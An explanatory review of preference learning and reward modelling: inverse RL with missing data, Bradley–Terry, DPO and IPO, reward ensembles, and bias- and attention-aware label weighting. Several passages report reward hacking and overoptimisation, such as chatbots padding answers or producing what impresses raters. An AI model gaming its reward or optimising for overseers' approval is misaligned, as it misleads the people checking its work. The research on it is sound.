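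If demonstrations are hard to collect, the developer has to choose which environments to use. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a two-phase method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The system first collects demonstrations in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then collects each further demonstration in the environment where it has the most left to learn.

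To find that environment, the system compares the information each environment offers with the information it already has. If only one number is unknown, the comparison is a ratio. Suppose the system has gathered 50 units of information about how much a commuter minds traffic, but only 1 unit about how much she minds hills. Another walk along a flat, busy road offers 1 unit about traffic, for a ratio of 0.02. A quiet walk uphill offers 1 unit about hills, for a ratio of 1, so the system chooses the uphill walk.

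Villin and colleagues prove that, once the first phase has gone on long enough, the loss from using the inferred rewards in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that the alternatives needed to learn rewards that transferred equally well.

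The proof assumes that the expert acts optimally in every environment, apart from noise of a known strength, and that her reward is a weighted sum of known features. If she falls short of this, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the shortfall. The method therefore separates rival reward functions under a single cognitive model and doesn't look for environments in which rival cognitive models disagree.

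A developer could deliberately look for evidence that tells competing models apart. Suppose someone never crosses town for a free concert. She may dislike music, or she may give too little weight to anything more than a few minutes away. If she goes to a free concert next door, dislike becomes much less likely. But someone who mildly likes music and hates buses would also skip the distant concert and go to the nearby one, so this test doesn't show that she is short-sighted.

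A changed environment is also a fair test only if the person knows about the change. A commuter who hasn't heard about the repair will keep avoiding the gate, and a system that assumes she knows will infer that she doesn't want to use the park.

### Information missing from the record

Sometimes a person looks irrational only because the data omit something she knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't include it. Ordinary IRL might infer that B is better and that the doctors choose the wrong treatment a quarter of the time.

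Benac and colleagues measure how much information would have to be missing for the doctors to be right. Their method first uses ordinary IRL to find one reward function for all the patients. It then freezes that function and adds adjustments for each patient:

reward = shared reward + adjustments for this patient

The adjustments can differ between treatments and between regions of the recorded data, but they stay fixed throughout a patient's stay. The method searches for small adjustments that make the recorded actions look nearly optimal. If their total is small, the doctors would have needed to know only a little more than what was recorded.

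They tested this by deliberately hiding information. In a simulated navigation task, a hidden variable determined whether the expert turned left or right at one point, and the adjustments averaged 1.2 in size. The size was 1.1 when one hidden variable controlled two turns and 2.7 when two separate variables controlled them. The measure therefore tracked the amount of hidden information rather than the number of confusing decisions.

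They also used records of real intensive-care patients with low blood pressure:

| Information given to the system | Decisions matched by ordinary IRL | Decisions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly relevant measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

The match of about 90% isn't strong evidence that the explanation is right. Each patient had 30 possible adjustments for each of four treatment options, and the method fits them to the same decisions it tries to explain. The match reached 90% even when time was the system's only input. The values in the last column are more informative because they fell by more than half when the system received the relevant measurements and hardly changed when it received weak ones.

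This doesn't show whether the doctors are biased or better informed, because the method assumes that they are close to optimal. A doctor who makes worse decisions when she is tired would also need adjustments for the patients she saw while tired. The method measures how much missing information we have to assume in order to treat her decisions as right.

To go further, someone would have to collect data on the missing variable. Recording blood pressure should make the apparent mistakes disappear if it explains the doctors' choices, and change nothing if they were choosing at random a quarter of the time. But even a variable that explains every choice could reflect a bias rather than a reason. If doctors undertreated older patients out of prejudice, adding age to the record would also make their decisions look more consistent and shrink the adjustments.

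### Response times

How long someone takes to choose can separate explanations that the choice itself can't. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold. Let v be the difference in value between the options, which sets how fast the evidence builds up on average, and let a be the threshold. If the noise has a standard size,

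P(person picks the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. The formula for the choice is the Boltzmann model with β = 2a, so a higher threshold means a more careful person. Choices depend only on the product of a and v, but decision times also depend on their ratio.

A careful person with β = 3 who values soup 1 unit more than salad makes the same choices as a careless one with β = 1 who values it 3 units more. In the drift-diffusion model, however, the careful person takes nine times as long to decide on average, because her threshold is three times as high and her evidence builds up a third as fast. This follows from the model's equations, not from measurements of real people. Anyone applying it would have to subtract the time people spend reading the menu and reaching for a tray from the measured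 times.

Response times are less helpful when the evidence is poor. Someone who hardly cares what she eats and someone who cares but can't understand the menu both gather evidence slowly. With the same thresholds, they could make the same choices in the same time. Response times wouldn't reveal the canteen worker's mistake either, since she might reject salad equally quickly whether she hates it or is sure it contains nuts.

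### Teaching people to fit the model

A developer could try to influence people to follow a given preference model instead of looking for one that already fits them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a van earns points by collecting coins and reaching a destination. People learned the rules and point values, then said which of two short routes they preferred.

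The researchers tried to move people towards one of two rules. Under the total-reward rule, the better route is the one that has earned more points so far. Under the regret rule, it is the one that departs less from the best decisions. They used three interventions:

- **Showing the numbers.** People saw each route's total reward or regret while they were choosing.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback.
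- **Changing the question.** Instead of asking which path people preferred, the researchers asked which had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows the percentage of choices that each rule predicted correctly, first without the intervention and then with it. There were about 40 people in each group when the researchers showed the numbers, and only nine or ten in each of the other groups.

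| Intervention | Total-reward rule | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All the increases were statistically significant. The regret rule had less room to improve because it already predicted untrained people's choices fairly well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. In a version of the game with random outcomes, changing the question to encourage a third rule significantly moved people towards the regret rule instead.

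Rewards inferred from people's choices weren't always better when those choices fit the model more closely. Training people to use the total-reward rule in the same game made their choices much easier to predict, but the system learned good reward functions from them less often than from untrained people. The paper attributes this to known difficulties in identifying rewards with the total-reward model. Training people in the regret rule improved the inferred rewards in the new game, even though their choices there fit the rule no better than before.

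A more basic objection is that training people to fit a model may change what they express. Suppose a canteen trains its customers to say they prefer whichever lunch has fewer calories. A model that assumes people choose by calories will fit their answers well, but the answers will be poor evidence of which lunch they would enjoy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people turn their wants into answers, not the wants themselves. They could check the inferred rewards in their game because they had told people what the points were, but nobody could make that check with people's own preferences.

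A later survey of the training group makes this worry more concrete. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people who had learned the regret rule gave it an average of 6.3, but those who had learned the total-reward rule gave theirs 4.2. Many in the total-reward group were apparently following a rule they often thought was wrong. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the total-reward group for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

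### What people say about their own choices

Those ratings are also evidence that the regret rule describes people better, as are the choices of people who had received no training. This agreement is reassuring because someone can follow a rule without endorsing it.

Statements about mistakes could distinguish between explanations that fit a person's choices equally well. Bob, the long-term smoker, might keep smoking in every situation a developer could arrange, but he might also say that he wishes he didn't. To learn from this, a system needs a model of how people talk about themselves. Suppose someone who gave in to temptation says "I should have had the salad" 60% of the time, and someone who prefers doughnuts says it 30% of the time because it sounds responsible. Hearing it once then doubles the odds that the person gave in to temptation. Hearing it every evening may add very little,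 since a person who says it to sound responsible will probably keep saying it.

People also can't report mistakes they don't know they are making. The canteen worker doesn't know she is wrong about the nuts, but if someone asked why she avoids the salad, she could say it is because of the nuts.

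## Does the choice of cognitive model matter when AI systems are trained on human comparisons?

People who rate chatbot answers typically read two answers to the same prompt and click on the better one, rarely explaining their choice. The Bradley–Terry model is the predominant way to learn from these clicks, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). If the model's assumptions about raters are wrong, the error can affect every answer the chatbot later gives.

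### How comparisons become rewards

A reward model is usually a neural network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). If a rater preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the Bradley–Terry loss for that comparison is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher, and 0.05 if it scores 3 higher. If the preferred answer scores 3 lower, the loss is 3.05. Training adjusts the network to make the total loss over all the comparisons as small as possible.

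The developer then trains the chatbot to maximise

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the original chatbot

The KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those it gave before this training, and λ sets the penalty for moving. (Papers usually write β for λ, but here β is the rationality coefficient.) *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the known solution, in which the best chatbot multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the original chatbot was equally likely to give two answers, and one scores 1 higher, then at λ = 0.5 that answer becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other.

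A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), inverts this formula. It treats λ times the logarithm of (new probability / original probability) as the reward of an answer, and fits the chatbot directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry loss, so it makes the same assumption about raters.

### When all the raters agree

Suppose many raters compare answers A and B, and a share p of them prefer A. If the model can fit this pair freely, the difference in reward that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss is ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 1.1 when 75% prefer A and 4.6 when 99% do. When everyone prefers A, no difference minimises the loss, because a larger one always lowers it further.

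Unanimity is common in practice. If only one rater sees each pair, every pair has unanimous labels, even where a second rater would have disagreed. Inferring from one label that raters would always agree is statistical overfitting, like concluding from two salads that the canteen worker never buys soup on a rainy Tuesday. Real networks share parameters between pairs, and developers eventually stop training, so the learned differences stay finite. But their size may then depend on when training stopped as well as on what the raters thought.

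DPO is especially prone to this problem. Its reward is λ times a log ratio, so an infinite difference in reward requires an infinite log ratio, whatever the value of λ. The penalty meant to keep the chatbot near its original behaviour therefore stops working for that pair.

Azar and colleagues responded in 2023 with *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They observed that standard methods in effect maximise the log odds that people prefer the chatbot's answer, and log odds have no upper limit. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi give, the loss is

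loss = (z − 1)²

where z is λ times the log ratio for the preferred answer minus λ times the log ratio for the other. If a share p of raters prefer A, the best difference in A's favour is 2p − 1, so even unanimous raters can't push it above 1.

The table shows what this does to a chatbot that was originally equally likely to give A or B, with λ = 0.5.

| Raters who prefer A | Odds of A over B, Bradley–Terry | Odds of A over B, IPO |
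|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 75% | 9 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 90% | 81 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 99% | 9,801 to 1 | 7.1 to 1 |
| 100% | no limit | 7.4 to 1 |

IPO is a form of regularisation. It barely distinguishes an answer that 90% of raters prefer from one that 99% prefer, though the difference may be real. It also doesn't correct raters' errors. If 99% of them are misled by a confident wrong answer, IPO still favours that answer, only less strongly.

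### Training against the learned reward

A reward model can be accurate on the answers that raters saw but wrong about others, and a chatbot trained against it will tend to learn to give answers that the model mistakenly scores highly. For example, if raters tended to prefer longer answers, the chatbot may learn to pad its answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised against the smaller ones. As the answers moved further from the original ones, the score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose to a peak and then fell. This is called overoptimisation, and Raheja and Pochhi still use the same pair of curves to describe it in 2026. Because the 2022 experiment had no human raters, it doesn't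 show what happens when raters themselves make mistakes.

A newer experiment does include mistakes, though simulated ones. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which three out of four labels favoured a cognitively biased answer over the correct one. They fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and trained a language model against it. The language model's accuracy on the test questions fell from 42.4% to 1.8%, even though a quarter of the labels had favoured the correct answer.

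A bias that affects most raters can end up in nearly every answer, even when the reward model fits the labels accurately. If three-quarters of raters prefer the biased answer, the Bradley–Terry model correctly gives it a reward about 1.1 higher. Training then favors the answer with the higher reward instead of reproducing the 3-to-1 split.

The post *Thoughts on Human Models* describes a more general danger, which it calls overfitting to human approval at the expense of people's actual preferences. In its example, an AI system is asked to design a city's transport network. If the system has learned what people approve of, its design will reflect both what works and what looks good to the people checking it, so their approval is weaker evidence that the design works. The post compares this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, and whose marks become a worse measure of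 what she knows.

Held-out comparisons from the same raters have the same weakness, because the raters will miss the same kinds of error in them.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers could train several reward models and trust a high score only if all of the models agree. These ensembles are less similar to the sets of rival cognitive models discussed so far than they appear.

Coste and colleagues tested the idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using Gao and colleagues' set-up. They optimised either the ensemble's lowest score or its average score minus a penalty for disagreement among members. Both methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein and colleagues, reports more mixed results. Ensembles did better than single reward models, particularly when their members were pretrained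 separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. But some reward exploitation remained because all the members made similar errors.

This is to be expected if the members differ only by chance. When data is scarce, random differences between networks lead to different scores, so disagreement is a useful warning of statistical overfitting. But the networks all learn the same thing when there is enough data, whether or not it is true.

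Suppose 70% of raters choose a confident answer over a cautious one. Five Bradley–Terry models trained from different random starts might estimate that the confident answer is worth between 0.8 and 0.9 more. Even the lowest estimate favours the confident answer. A rival cognitive model could assume that raters who don't check the facts give confident answers a bonus of 1.5. Under that model, the confident answer is really worth about 0.65 less than the cautious one. Because the two cognitive models rank the answers differently, the developer has a reason to ask some raters to check the facts before choosing.

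### Total reward or regret?

The best direct comparison of two assumptions about raters comes from *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, which tested the total-reward and regret rules against each other. Under the usual total-reward rule,

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(total reward of 1 − total reward of 2)

Under the regret rule, which the paper proposes instead,

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

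When actions have predictable results, the regret of a stretch is

regret = value of the starting situation − (total reward + value of the final situation)

Two short, hypothetical clips of a car show the difference. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet. The second has lower regret because the driver took the best available action. Most people would probably prefer the second clip.

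The paper also proves that if people judged by total reward, their comparisons would sometimes lack information that a system needs. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step changes the total reward of any two equally long clips by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which clip people prefer. But the robot now gains 1 point per step, and its best plan is to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions produce the same comparisons, so a system can't tell which one is correct. If people judged by regret, the comparisons would differ, because moving away from the goal is a mistake under the first reward function and sensible under the second. With unlimited regret-based comparisons of every possible pair, a system can always identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

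To test which assumption fits people better, the researchers used the same van game as the later experiments on training people to follow a preference model. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of routes. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

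They then calculated each model's average loss on held-out choices. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. These correspond to giving a typical choice a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%, so regret was better, but neither model predicted individual choices very well. A system that weighted the two models by their fit and treated all 1,812 choices as independent would still rely almost entirely on regret, because an advantage of about 0.05 per choice adds up to odds of more than 10³⁰ to 1 in its favour.

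The researchers also inferred rewards from these preferences and measured how many points an agent earned by planning with those rewards. With about 180 preferences or more, both models led to near-optimal behaviour, although the regret model usually earned slightly more points. With between 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often. These results include a second batch of comparisons that the researchers collected solely to improve the total-reward model's performance. Without that batch, the total-reward model did worse than moving at random.

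This study measured both how well each assumption predicted the labels and how good the resulting behaviour was. It compared the two without combining them. A system that combined them could allow for people who judge some clips by their results and others by the quality of the decisions.

How much the result matters for chatbots is less clear. The paper shows that the two models become identical when both stretches start from the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. If the user will reply or act on the advice, the final situations differ in value and the choice of model matters again.

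### Giving biased labels less weight

Horter and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model but let β vary from one comparison to the next. In their example, the Linda problem, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who was concerned about discrimination. Most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model with a fixed β treats such a judgement as evidence about what the rater wants from a good answer, whereas Horter and colleagues would rather treat it as weak evidence.

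They ask a language model to estimate D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how suddenly it falls. D depends on the answer the rater chose and not only on the question. Someone who avoids the trap in the Linda problem therefore keeps a high β.

Letting β vary between labels can overturn a majority. Suppose three labels favour a biased answer and one favours the correct answer. With β fixed at 1, the biased answer scores 1.1 higher. With β fixed at 0.5, it scores 2.2 higher, so lowering β equally for every label doesn't help. But if β is 0.1 for the three biased labels and 0.9 for the other, the correct answer scores about 1.7 higher. When the two answers start with equal scores, each label's influence is proportional to its β, so one label can outweigh three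 if its β is more than three times theirs.

Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The table shows how often the trained language model gave the correct answer.

| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β, and random values, did about as badly as β = 1 when there were three biased labels for each correct one. A smaller test on another dataset gave similar results, with 49.2% correct against 9–10%. The improvement over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant there, because the test had only 21 questions.

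The method's main weakness is that it depends on the judge. For the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the correct-answer rate rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the rate rose by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts in those cases. The judge may have supplied much of the right answer, with the human labels adding little. Comparing the method with a system trained only on the judge's verdicts would help settle this, since comparisons with fixed and random values of β can't.

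The test measured the quality of the trained model's answers, using the correct answers as a proxy for what people would choose on reflection. That seems fair for the Linda problem, but it would be much less fair for questions of taste or for a person's wish to live for the moment. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and say they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long-standing evidence that people choose less rationally. All their biased labels were simulated, so the results don't show how well a judge would spot mistakes among the varied reasons behind real raters' choices.

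Varying β doesn't fully combine rival cognitive models either. A low β means that the system treats a label as nearly random. But β doesn't represent how anchoring or the Linda mistake works, so the system can't use the direction of a known bias to learn more from a biased label.

### Imitating human misperception

Training methods can also copy a human bias instead of correcting for it. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) try to explain why "online" training, in which a model learns from feedback on its own fresh outputs, usually works better than "offline" training on a fixed dataset. Their explanation draws on prospect theory's account of how people distort probabilities, such as by overestimating their chance of winning a lottery jackpot.

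Liu and colleagues argue that people have a similarly distorted impression of what a model is likely to produce, and that online training matches this impression more closely. Popular online algorithms also limit, or "clip", how much one output can change the model. Engineers introduced clipping to keep training stable, but Liu and colleagues prove that it reproduces a bias in how people perceive probability.

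The researchers then deliberately built this bias into other training methods. Chicago Booth's article on the research, *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, describes two changes. The first regularly updates the reference model, which the trained model is penalized for departing from. The second makes the clipping asymmetric, so that it limits upward and downward changes differently.

With these changes, offline training matched online training in the experiments and ran up to six times faster. On tasks such as writing an email, models trained with the ordinary offline method beat GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, just over 15% of the time. Models trained with the modified method beat it about 25% of the time, about the same as with online training. On a set of 500 maths problems, models trained with the online and modified methods both scored about 59%, although the modified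 method sampled new training data 64 times less often.

These tests measure policy quality. A reward model scored the writing tasks, and the maths problems had right answers, so neither test showed whether the model served people's considered preferences. The psychological explanation also remains open, because a fresher reference model and different clipping might help for engineering reasons unrelated to how people see probabilities. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers present prospect theory as one possible explanation, and the match with online training as an empirical regularity they can't guarantee.

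For someone trying to infer a rater's preferences, a model of her misperception can help work out what she would have chosen without it. But building the same misperception into training may make a system better at producing answers that impress her.

### When raters don't notice the difference

A close vote between two answers may mean that they are about equally good. It may also mean that one is much better and few raters noticed, perhaps because its rival contains a subtle error. The Bradley–Terry model interprets both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates them with the formula

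log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The default is a tendency to choose A for reasons unrelated to its value, such as its position on the screen. The attention term plays the role of β but can differ for every pair of answers.

If raters paid equal attention in every comparison and had no defaults, the Bradley–Terry model would rank the answers correctly. Xing shows that when attention varies, the model can misrank them even if most raters choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. A is long and technical, so raters often miss its strengths, but they easily see that B is better than C. The model can then rank B above A.

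| Comparison | Difference in value | Attention | Raters who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

If each comparison is equally common, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B gets the highest reward because raters preferred it to C by such a wide margin, even though most raters preferred A to B. Adding more raters would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the order.

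A rival model that let attention vary could do better here. If there are no defaults, the majority always chooses the better option, so the system could rank A first, although it couldn't tell how much better A is. If defaults can vary too, the system can't recover even the ranking. Xing proves that any set of rewards can then explain any set of choices, because a suitable default for each pair can account for any mismatch between them. This result is similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem but weaker, and again a larger network or more labels of the same kind won't help.

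When raters are less attentive, a developer needs more labels to find out which of two answers is better, even if the developer knows how attentive the raters are. The number of labels needed grows with 1 / (attention × difference)², where difference is how much better one answer is than the other. If raters are a tenth as attentive, the developer needs about a hundred times as many labels. It may be cheaper to give a few raters more time or better tools than to collect the extra labels.

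Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If each model had a single score, the log odds for A over C should equal those for A over B plus those for B over C, apart from chance. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the variation, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where each model did have a single score (p = 0.008).

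The effect was real but small, and a single score still predicted the votes almost as well as any model could. The effect also weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Uneven attention is one possible cause, but the votes combine many people and prompts, so the same inconsistency could also arise if some raters cared most about accuracy and others about style. Xing tested how well scores describe votes, but didn't train a chatbot or measure anyone's considered preferences.

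A second dataset gives more direct evidence of uneven attention, though not about preferences. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the right answers. The effect of a given difference in closeness on people's choices varied sixfold between individuals. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time gave a little information about the size of the difference, but a single choice gave almost none. This supports the idea that recording decision times could help, though judging a chatbot's answer involves reading and thinking that these trials didn't.

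### What a wrong Bradley–Terry model learns

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no single set of scores fits the raters' choices, as in the example with A, B and C, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to unlimited data yields the one closest to the real choice probabilities. "Closest" means having the smallest average KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

The result therefore depends on which questions the developer asks. If the developer asks raters to compare A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, the fitted model now ranks A first, even though the raters and their choices are the same as before. A developer who saw only the ranking might think the raters had changed their minds.

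Pukdee and colleagues checked their theorem with simulated choices among 16 items. When the choices followed a Bradley–Terry model, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons. When the researchers distorted the choices so that no scores could fit them, the error was still 6.6 points. In both cases the learned scores approached the same target, as the theorem implies, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which process produced the choices.

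The paper also gives a condition under which the Bradley–Terry model is certain to be adequate. Suppose that, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from separate sources, and that knowing one tells you nothing more about the other. The fitted reward of an answer is then

r = ln(probability that the first source produces it / probability that the second source does)

Developers sometimes create comparison data with one generator of good answers and another of bad ones. The Bradley–Terry model will then fit perfectly, but the reward measures what distinguishes the two generators. If the good generator also writes longer answers, the reward will increase with length even if nobody wants longer answers. When someone instead produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two answers are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model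 may not fit.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets and tested them all on prompts from one of them, UltraFeedback. The reward model trained on UltraFeedback chose the expected answer 82.2% of the time. The one trained on SHP, another general dataset, scored 78.4%, and those trained on two datasets focused more on safety scored 74.0% and 74.8%. They attribute the gap partly to coverage, meaning how much the training comparisons reveal about the reward differences that matter in the test.

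The expected answers came from another reward model, not from people, so the percentages measure how often two learned models agree. If both models had learned to reward the same confident mistakes, their agreement would look like accuracy.
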